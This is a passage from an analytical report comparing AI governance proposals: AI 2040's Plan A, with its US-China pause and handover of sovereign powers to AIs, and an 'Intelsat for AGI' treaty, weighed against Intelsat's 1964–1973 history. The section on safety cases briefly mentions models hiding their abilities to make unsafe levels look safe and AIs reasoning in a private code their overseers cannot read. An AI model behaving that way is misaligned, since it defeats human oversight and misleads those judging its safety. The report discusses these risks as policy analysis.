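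These reviewers can object, but governments settle the disputes. In the scenario's example from 2031, which a critic quotes in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a Chinese company finds a promising way to let AIs learn on the job. Chinese regulators think it is fine, but American regulators want to ban it, partly because a safety case depends on studying a model before release, and a model that learns on the job would keep changing afterwards. The US president calls Xi Jinping, they bargain and threaten each other, and Xi agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too. The general rule is that a practice is banned everywhere if "a majority of nations (weighted by bargaining clout)" judges it unsafe.

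No outsider could apply that rule, because clout can't be measured. The critic objected that countries sign agreements largely to replace contests of strength with procedures, and that neither power would let the other threaten its economy without knowing how they would settle disputes. Kokotajlo replied that his team had debated how much structure to impose and chose to let governments handle disputes case by case. He offered to adopt a better procedure if anyone proposed one. Until then, he argued, open research combined with each side's ability to destroy the other's new data centres would still be a significant improvement on the present.

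Countries might struggle to agree on a procedure. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman points out that countries can share a fear of AI and still disagree about who sets the capability thresholds and how to divide the gains. The plan gives China access to American algorithms and time to catch up, which Washington might not accept. Beijing would see a deal that preserved a large American lead as containment. Other countries would join as what Alexander calls "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers", so they couldn't break a tie.

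If the two governments can't agree, each can fall back on destroying the other's data centres, which AI 2040 calls mutually assured compute destruction. It is mainly meant for a collapse of the whole agreement. If the inspections ended, each country would fear that the other had started racing, with far more chips than existed when they signed. They would therefore destroy the data centres built since then and keep the older ones, returning them to roughly where they began.

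The threat might work less well than its nuclear equivalent. Radar can detect a missile launch, but as the critic observes, the warning of a dangerous AI would come from experts who disagree. A country that depended less on AI chips might also destroy everybody's chips to gain an advantage unrelated to safety.

### What the year 2040 stands for

Plan A delays superintelligence until certain conditions are met, which in the story happens in 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) makes the year sound like a deadline by saying that the plan "calls for delaying the development of superintelligence to 2040". Rodriguez and Cox explain that the plan allows the pause to go on indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved. Similarly, an author wrote in the AI Futures Project's online discussion with readers that if alignment took longer than a couple of years, the scenario would look much the same but stretch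 over more years.

Alexander, who stresses that he is giving only his own opinion, says superintelligence follows soon after the handover in AI 2040 "just for narrative flow". If the aligned AIs said they needed until 2100 to be sure, he would give them that long. He is also imprecise about the length of the pause, describing about ten years of alignment work starting in the mid-2030s but also saying the AIs might be ready by around 2040.

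The dates also depend on a forecast. The authors started from 2030 because it was Larsen's median estimate for superintelligence and because they wanted their scenarios to cover different years. Kokotajlo's own median for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028. A government that accepted his estimate would have to make the deal sooner, and might also meet the later conditions sooner.

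### Who would control the superintelligence

The handover comes before superintelligence and has a less demanding condition, because people need to trust only the AIs they already have. Alexander describes government as having two layers. Aligned AIs would take over the sovereignty layer, including control of nuclear weapons, and people would keep the policy layer. A president could still run the country day to day, but an AI would refuse orders to launch missiles for no reason or help with a coup.

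The handover is meant to remove the danger that people will break the deal, cheat on it or start a war. The Consortium (the plan's name for the agreement between countries) and its inspectors also have the job of preventing cheating. On this reasoning, the AIs would take over that job, which is closer to a transfer of the Consortium's role than to its dissolution. The inspectors might stay on to help the AIs, but people would no longer have the final say.

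No single government or company would control the AIs that build the superintelligence. Alexander expects each country to give its AIs its own values or let companies and individuals choose, and the AIs would then settle their conflicts by bargaining. Once superintelligence exists, it would help human governments plan the long-term future, including who gets which galaxies. The scenario's epilogue describes a treaty that divides up space and bans slavery and torture. One author told readers that they wanted to make the outcome concrete, but that in practice people should mostly leave such questions to the AIs by then.

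This end condition is strange for anyone worried about permanent power, because Plan A tries to keep everything reversible until the handover, which probably isn't reversible. The plan is meant to stop a few people from controlling superintelligence, but it would end by giving AIs a veto over everyone, including elected leaders. That might be safer than leaving presidents in control of the missiles if the AIs really were aligned, but if people were wrong about that, they would have no inspectors or data-centre strikes to fall back on.

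Kokotajlo and Alexander sketch Plan A's end conditions. They explain what happens if the deal fails more clearly than who decides that it has succeeded.

| Question | Ending the pause | Breakdown of the deal |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Sketched: the AIs are aligned, then a method exists that works for superintelligence | Sketched: the countries stop being transparent to each other |
| Evidence | Sketched: safety cases and, ideally, mathematical proofs | Sketched: inspectors lose access to data centres |
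| Verifier | Sketched: regulators, outside assessors and the public | Sketched: each side's own inspectors |
| Decider | Sketched: governments bargain, and the powerful count for more | Sketched: either the United States or China |
| What follows | Sketched: AIs take over sovereign powers and later build superintelligence | Specified: the two sides destroy data centres built since the deal |
| Default | Sketched: the pause continues | Sketched: the deal continues while inspections do |

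If the pause lasted for decades, the monitoring would too. The critic of the deal warns that officials would have physical access to the data centres through which most business and politics would flow. By his figures, only the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips worldwide could serve customers with a full guarantee that nobody kept their data, while up to 100 billion could run without one. Kokotajlo answered that Plan A would still work if a much larger share of chips had that guarantee, and that racing would concentrate power more. He told Lawfare that governments would watch research closely but would not monitor customers' conversations any more than they do today.

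### Why the authors wouldn't wait fifty years

Arms-control treaties are the main precedent for the claim that the deal will break down. Alexander notes that the START treaties between Russia and the United States lasted a few decades, until Russia suspended New START in 2023 and it expired in 2026. The Iran nuclear deal lasted barely two years before the United States left. If the deal only bought time, its collapse would leave the world where it started, so he wants governments to get what they need from the deal within a decade or two.

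The missing 1.5% of chips set another limit. If China hid that share of its own chips and used them for a secret project, the project would have the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s. In the scenario, the world has 200 million at the start of 2029 and uses about half of them for AI research. One reader asked why a secret project would need more than ten years for work that the leading companies were about to finish in one. The reason is mainly that it would have less compute. By Kokotajlo's rule of thumb, research goes about three times slower with a tenth of the chips. With a two-hundredth of the chips that the rest of the world used for research, the secret project would take about 12 years to do a year's work.

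Technical progress outside the deal would also weaken it. If training a dangerous AI eventually took only a university department's computers, inspectors could no longer find everyone able to do it. Governments could easily slow this progress for a while, but stopping it might take controls that Alexander considers authoritarian. He adds that a long delay leaves people exposed to nuclear war and engineered pandemics, which advanced AI might help prevent.

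These arguments support some limit, but Plan A makes the problem worse in one way. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* points out that the deal restrains software while the world keeps building chips. By its figures, total compute grows a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040, and each tenfold increase would make a runaway burst of AI progress five times faster. A burst that would take a year at the start of the deal would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Kokotajlo's rule of thumb implies a smaller speedup, with the burst taking about five weeks in 2033 and four days in 2040.

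The more AI progress depends on chips, the more slowly a secret project would catch up, but the more sudden and dangerous a collapse of the deal would be. The strength of this dependence is uncertain. If it is very strong, a secret project would not be a worry for decades. Destroying the new data centres would remove most of the extra speed if both sides did it before anyone finished training, but it wouldn't remove the algorithms that researchers had published in the meantime.

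The case for hurrying also weakens as the story goes on. Lie detectors that work well on people eventually make cheating much harder and agreements more stable. One author says that by 2040 the governments are very confident that no secret project exists. A reader asked why the governments would still rush the handover if everything was going so well by 2038. A possible answer, based on Forethought's argument, is that a breakdown would be less likely by then but far more destructive.

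### Plan S and longer delays

AI 2040 takes Plan S seriously, and one of its authors told a reader that it "might even be better than Plan A". Its main objection is that a shutdown would probably break down before anyone had used better AIs to make much progress on alignment. Expecting a deal to last fifty years is a good reason to prefer Plan S, but someone who expects it to last only ten should prefer Plan A.

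Some readers wanted to make a shutdown hard to reverse. One suggested that the United States, China and their allies destroy many of the existing AI chips, along with the factories that make them and the machines those factories use. He estimated that if the deal then collapsed, the world would need 10 to 20 years to rebuild, and governments could use that time to revive the deal. He would be content to wait a century, hoping that the United States and China might by then get on as well as France and Germany do now.

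An author replied that this was plausibly as good as Plan A or better, but that it would make secret projects more dangerous. A hidden stock of 100,000 chips gives little advantage in a world full of data centres, but if there were none, it might give its owner superintelligence while everyone else was still negotiating how to restart. The reader thought that spies would probably discover such a project, and that chips tend to fail after about five years. The dispute mostly depends on how quickly a small secret team would improve its algorithms, which neither of them could show.

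Another proposal, which its supporter calls Plan A*, keeps much of Plan A but restricts the supply of computing power instead of trying to slow algorithmic progress. He thinks that in many cases this restriction would by itself delay superintelligence by 15 to 30 years, a range that includes the 20 years in A Narrow Path. It would also leave much less hardware for a race if the deal collapsed, though the world would have fewer AIs to work on alignment.

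One reader wanted more time so that people could be made more intelligent, through genetics for instance, before they decide whether to build superintelligence at all. The reader thought alignment might be so hard that there was no better option. Kokotajlo replied that raising the whole world's intelligence substantially would take at least 40 years and probably more than 60, and that more intelligent people might just race faster. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, accepts that a slower plan would be better if governments could achieve it, but doubts how much they can achieve.

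### Can the safety cases bear the weight?

Several readers doubted that people could keep millions of AIs as capable as the best human experts under control for years. One thought that by then humanity would no longer have a choice about handing over power. An author replied that transparency and a slower pace would let companies make their controls strong enough for AIs up to about that level. If he was wrong, governments would have to pause at whatever lower level of capability could still be controlled. The reader suggested that models might have already passed that level, before they learned to reason at length.

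The reply is reasonable, but the height of the ceiling then depends on recognizing in time that control has stopped working. A model that hides its abilities could make an unsafe level look safe. New methods can also undo old safety cases, as the example of learning on the job shows. In another example, from Kokotajlo, AIs begin to reason in a private code that people can't read, which removes one of their overseers' main checks.

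A more ordinary worry is that regulators wouldn't keep up. One reader imagines an Indian company publishing a vague paper about making its chatbot smoother to use. Academics notice that the model also seems smarter. By the time a small American safety agency raises the matter with India, other companies have copied the method. A month later, evidence appears that the method may make models more inclined to deceive people, but the president is busy with a war and several other complaints about AI. The reader doubted that such a system could slow progress by more than a factor of two, and would rather have governments control chips, because they can count them.

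The authors partly accept this. They had hoped that companies would invest less in new algorithms if required to publish them, but their co-author Romeo Dean conceded on a podcast that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulation. The scenario's appendix on how Plan A might fail describes officials who defer too much to the companies they oversee, and leaders who approve a weak safety case because they want the project to succeed. Transparency would let outsiders object in these cases, but the officials could still overrule them.

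A safety case for the handover would also have to cover questions beyond security. One reader pointed out that an AI might be well aligned and still be bad at philosophy, and that Plan A relies on AIs to help settle moral questions on which the long-term future depends. An author agreed that AIs might not become good at philosophy by default and called this a big concern. He hoped that people would make progress on the problem while working with human-level AIs for years, and said he wished the team had thought and written about it more carefully.

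## An AGI project on the Intelsat model

The governments in AI 2040 bargain over each dispute as it comes up. William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research nonprofit in Oxford, propose a founding treaty that sets a deadline for one large renegotiation. Their precedent is Intelsat, the consortium that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members began in 1964 under temporary rules that favoured the United States, and planned to replace them within about five years.

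MacAskill and Hadshar first argued for the comparison in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). In January 2026, Forethought published the latest version of the plan, a research note by MacAskill that includes a plain-English draft treaty for what he calls "Intelsat for AGI". He expects many of the specifics to be wrong, but thinks governments might need a detailed plan if political opinion changed suddenly. According to Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), the researchers don't currently plan to take most of this work further.

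A companion note, Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), explains why the arrangement should be temporary. If AI progress sped up enough after AGI, the first project to build it could get so far ahead that it became a de facto world government. It might then give power back to other countries, but it wouldn't have to. Designing a good world government is very hard, and people would probably do it better with more thought and help from advanced AI. The note therefore recommends that the first rules expire or come up for renegotiation after a set number of years.

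### Nine founders and 52% of the votes

Five of the nine founding members would be the countries of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The other four would be the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which have companies that chipmaking depends on. MacAskill leaves out Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, to improve the chance that China will join later. Any country could buy shares, and so could large companies.

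Members could train a model with more than 10^27 operations only if the project approved it and could verify that the model wasn't learning to automate much of AI research. The threshold is a thousand times the one proposed for MAGIC, so companies would have far more freedom than under that plan. The project would hire one or more companies to build AGI and eventually superintelligence.

Votes would be proportional to shares. The United States would have 52%, and the other eight founders would have 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries that keep the rules, whether or not they join, and the project would sell the remaining 23% in stages. With a majority of the votes, the United States could make most decisions alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model's weights, setting limits on the AI's values or amending the treaty, would need two-thirds of the votes. MacAskill's summary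 adds that two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine, must also agree.

The second requirement, the other founders' consent, matters because companies could own shares but not vote them. If companies bought the entire 23% and the project counted only voting shares, the United States would have 52 of 77 percentage points, or 67.5%. That is just over two-thirds, so without the consent requirement it could take major decisions alone too. The draft treaty text leaves that requirement out.

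MacAskill also wants physical safeguards against an American takeover. Half of the project's data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of all nine founding countries would have access to kill switches. If the technology allows, the project would encrypt its model weights and give each founder a part, so that nobody could decrypt them unless six founders agreed.

Under the draft treaty, all of these arrangements are interim. "Definitive arrangements" must follow within five years after AGI is developed or in 2045, whichever is sooner. Members would have until 2037 if the project built AGI in 2032, but only until 2045 if it built AGI in 2043.

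The clock might also start late. The draft defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks, at any level of expertise, more cheaply than people can. That seems to include physical work, so a system that had automated AI research but couldn't lay bricks might not count. An expert committee would settle any doubt about when AGI was reached. Appointing the committee isn't on the list of major decisions, so the United States could apparently choose its members.

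### The 1964 bargain

President Kennedy announced the plan for a global satellite system in May 1961, in the same speech that proposed the moon landing. The next year Congress created the Communications Satellite Corporation (Comsat), a private company under partial government influence, to build the system with other countries. The United States was far ahead in satellite technology and could have built the system alone. But it wanted a quick victory over the Soviet Union in the contest for influence in developing countries, and a purely American system would have been less effective propaganda.

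The governments opened the interim agreement for signature on 20 August 1964. The treaty text, in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), includes a list of quotas that fixed each member's share of the costs and the votes. Comsat, which signed for the United States, had 61.0%. Britain had 8.4%, and France and West Germany had 6.1% each. (Forethought gives the American share as 60.1%, but the quotas add up to 100% only if it was 61.0%.)

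Countries that joined later could take no more than 17% in total, and every other member's quota would shrink in proportion. The American share could therefore fall no lower than 83% of 61.0%, or about 50.6%. MacAskill's 52% is close to that minimum.

The United States still needed at least 12.5 percentage points of support from other members to choose a type of satellite, approve a budget or place a large contract. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5 points between them, so it also needed some European votes. If the committee couldn't agree within 60 days on certain decisions about the first satellites, the threshold fell to 8.5 points, and the Europeans could no longer block the decision. In practice, the committee decided most matters unanimously.

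Europe accepted these terms partly because they were temporary. Both sides expected the American lead to shrink, which would strengthen Europe's bargaining position later. According to Forethought, the American negotiators knew they had to make promises about the permanent agreement to get early control, and they tried to make the interim period as long as they could. They cared most about the first decisions, especially the choice of high-orbit satellites that would also serve poorer countries. A commercial system planned by AT&T, the American telephone company, would probably have concentrated on traffic with Europe.

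### Three years late

Article IX of the interim agreement set a timetable for the permanent one. The members kept to it until the negotiations began.

| Step | Planned in 1964 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The committee reports on the options | By 1 January 1969 | December 1968 |
| The United States convenes a conference | Within three months of the report | 24 February 1969 |
| Delegates agree on a text | No date | May 1971 |
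| The permanent agreement takes effect | By 1 January 1970 | February 1973 |

The first conference lasted less than four weeks, and delegates spent part of it on procedure. Intelsat's *List of Documents* (1969) includes provisional and adopted versions of the agenda, the rules and the committee structure. A preparatory committee then met three times to reduce the number of rival proposals. The target date had passed by the time a second conference opened in February 1970. Japan and Australia offered a compromise there, and a working group spent the rest of the year drafting. A final conference finished the text in the spring of 1971. Governments could sign the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971) from 20 August that year, but it took until December 1972 for two-thirds of the members to join.

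Meanwhile the interim agreement stayed in force, because Article XV extended it until the permanent one replaced it. It lasted eight and a half years instead of the planned five and a half or so. During the extra three years, the United States kept its majority and Comsat continued to manage the system.

The United States could have held out for longer. The new agreement needed the support of states with two-thirds of the interim quotas, so it could not take effect without American consent. It would also have lapsed if too few states had joined within eighteen months. It came into force on 12 February 1973, eight days before the deadline.

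The permanent agreement capped the United States at 40% of the votes, however much it used the satellites. Comsat lost management of the system after a transition that ended in 1979. Every member state got one vote in a new assembly, and countries gained a procedure for setting up separate regional systems. The United States probably accepted these terms because it still needed the other members. They owned the land for the ground stations, and an international body with one vote per country allocated the radio frequencies.

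Intelsat's near-monopoly then weakened for reasons that no treaty had specified. Regional satellite systems began competing with it in the 1980s, and undersea fibre-optic cables took much of its telephone traffic in the 1990s. After the Cold War, the United States also had less need of it to win friends. Rich countries stopped supporting the arrangement, and Intelsat became a private company in 2001. A small intergovernmental organization survived to check that the company kept serving poorer countries. In the report's terms, this was a handover rather than a dissolution. It would be harder to repeat with AGI because the members would have forbidden the most dangerous competition.

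### Why negotiators choose short terms

Temporary agreements are common. Barbara Koremenos, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, built a random sample of 234 agreements from the United Nations Treaty Series, dating from 1925 to 2004 and covering economics, the environment, human rights and security. In *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (2019), she reports that most of them have a fixed term, and that states often follow one fixed-term agreement with another. According to her 2016 book, *The Continent of International Law*, just over half of the environmental agreements have a fixed term, compared with more than 80% of the economic ones.

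Koremenos wanted to know whether states choose fixed terms because they are uncertain about the future. One set of coders rated the problem behind each agreement and another recorded its design, so knowing an agreement's length couldn't influence the rating. Uncertainty counted as high if outside events could substantially change who gained from the agreement, or if it was very unclear how the agreement would work in practice. By this measure, 60% of the sample had high uncertainty. She found strong statistical support for the idea that high-uncertainty agreements are more likely to have a fixed term, other things being equal.

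A government that signs a permanent deal may find ten years later that prices or technology have moved against it. If it expects that, it may refuse to sign, or sign and then cheat. A fixed term works like insurance by limiting how much the government can lose. Koremenos (2005) worked this out formally in *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, concluding that states should use fixed terms more when they are more uncertain or more averse to risk, and less when such terms have larger drawbacks.

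In her earlier model, from *Loosening the Ties that Bind*, renegotiation is most useful when states can learn from experience how an agreement divides the gains. States learn less if the results vary a lot for unrelated reasons. That could be a serious problem five years after AGI, when governments might struggle to separate the project's effects from everything else that had changed.

The 1962 International Coffee Agreement, one of Koremenos's clearest cases, gave each producing country an export quota to keep prices up. Brazil and Colombia wanted to make their large shares permanent, while African producers whose harvests were growing quickly wanted room to expand. She thinks the dispute would have been intractable without a fixed term. Later agreements changed the quotas, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2% in 1962 to 30.8% in 1983. The members stopped using quotas once they no longer needed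 them.

Brazil and the United States were both leaders, but their rivals had grown stronger by the time they renegotiated, and both gave up part of their share. An AGI project might instead widen its largest member's lead.

### If the first term ends after AGI

Suppose nine countries start the project in 2028 and it builds AGI in 2032. By 2035 its AIs are designing better chips than any company can, and could help whoever commands them disable other countries' weapons. The new arrangements are due in 2037. Britain, Japan and the other founders propose cutting the American vote from 52% to 40%, as Intelsat's members did, and the American president refuses.

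The other members can't outvote the United States, since they have at most 48% of the vote. The draft treaty has no rule for what happens if the talks fail. If the interim rules continued, as Intelsat's did, the United States could keep its majority indefinitely. If they lapsed, every member would lose its votes, and the legal limits on what the United States could do with the data centres on its soil would end.

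The other founders could threaten to use the kill switches. MacAskill doesn't specify whether one leader could act alone. If one could, New Zealand could shut down the project over an unrelated quarrel, but if all nine had to agree, the United States could block a shutdown. By 2037 the founders' own hospitals and power grids might also run on the project's AIs, which would make the threat harder to believe. Withholding their parts of the encrypted weights would be a more precise threat, but computers have to decrypt weights to run a model, and American officials would control the buildings that housed half of the computers.

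Chips also give the other countries some leverage. Dutch machines are essential for making the most advanced chips, and Japanese, German and South Korean firms supply other vital parts. Forethought acknowledges that this dependence could end if the United States built up its own industry or already had enough chips. Five years of help from AGI might be enough to end it.

MacAskill proposes that other democracies use this leverage at the beginning, by forming a coalition before they negotiate with the United States. They could offer money, researchers and a secure supply of chips, and threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment or sell it to China. He thinks the threats may not need to be very credible, because the United States would give up little and still decide most things. In return, the other countries would get the switches, the split weights and a say in major decisions before anybody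 had AGI.

If those safeguards worked, the decisive technology would belong to the project, and the United States couldn't use it alone. It would then have a good reason to renegotiate, since it might lose access to the models if it refused. This answer is reasonable, but it depends on hardware and encryption withstanding the world's strongest government for years, possibly with AGI to help it. Forethought concedes that the United States might be less willing to give up later influence for early control if its dominance were growing. It leaves open whether members could enforce any commitment against a country with a decisive advantage.

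A fixed term might help the country it was supposed to restrain. *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* argues that a state expecting to become more powerful gives something up when it accepts terms that make an agreement harder to leave. If the United States expected to gain power from AGI, it would have reason to welcome a deadline for new terms, and the other members would have reason to fear one. In 1964 their interests were reversed. In the example, the American president might ask in 2037 for 70% of the votes and an end to the kill switches.

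The end conditions of both the 1964 agreement and the AGI draft count as sketched under the grading rule, because neither document fully specifies how to decide on the successor.

| Question | Intelsat's interim agreement | Intelsat for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Specified: a permanent agreement takes effect, with a target of 1 January 1970 | Specified: five years after AGI, or 2045 if sooner |
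| Evidence | Specified: the new agreement is in force | Sketched: AI does nearly all useful tasks more cheaply than people |
| Verifier | Specified: anyone can check | Sketched: an expert committee, with no rule for appointing it |
| Decider | Sketched: a conference, with no voting rule | Sketched: two-thirds of votes for amendments, with no rule for the new arrangements |
| What follows | Sketched: a successor within four stated principles | Undefined: "definitive arrangements" |
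| Default | Specified: the interim rules continue | Undefined |

### Moving the talks forward

The other founders would have more leverage if they renegotiated before AGI. A similar proposal in the same series would have the United States pause frontier development for one month when AI crossed certain capability thresholds, and invite other countries to draft treaties on the problems ahead. Forethought says it is unclear whether enforcement and the technical details would work. The schedule also looks very optimistic, since Intelsat's delegates needed about 27 months to agree on a text for satellites.

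Holding talks early would also lose the main benefit of an interim period, which is that people would know more when they chose the permanent rules. But early talks need not settle every rule. The 1964 agreement left the form of the permanent organization open but set four requirements for it. The organization had to keep the original aims, admit any member of the International Telecommunication Union, protect members' investments, and give all members a chance to help determine general policy. The AGI draft lists no such requirements.

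Its drafters could add a deadline and a fallback that the United States would dislike. For instance, no country could have more than 40% of the votes after the deadline, and the founders' shared permission to decrypt the weights would expire on the same day. The United States would then need a new agreement to keep running the models lawfully, so it would lose more by refusing one than it did at Intelsat. However, any four founders could also hold up the renewal, because the remaining five would be too few to approve it.

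The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggests avoiding a treaty organization. His *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* proposes that a company with shareholders around the world build AGI under the laws of its home country. If the company were based in the United States, the government could still stop it from releasing unsafe products, but legal and corporate measures would make seizing the company as difficult and costly as possible. Foreign investors wouldn't have to wait for a renegotiation to get a stake. But they would rely on American law to restrain the American government, even after the company had built something it badly wanted.
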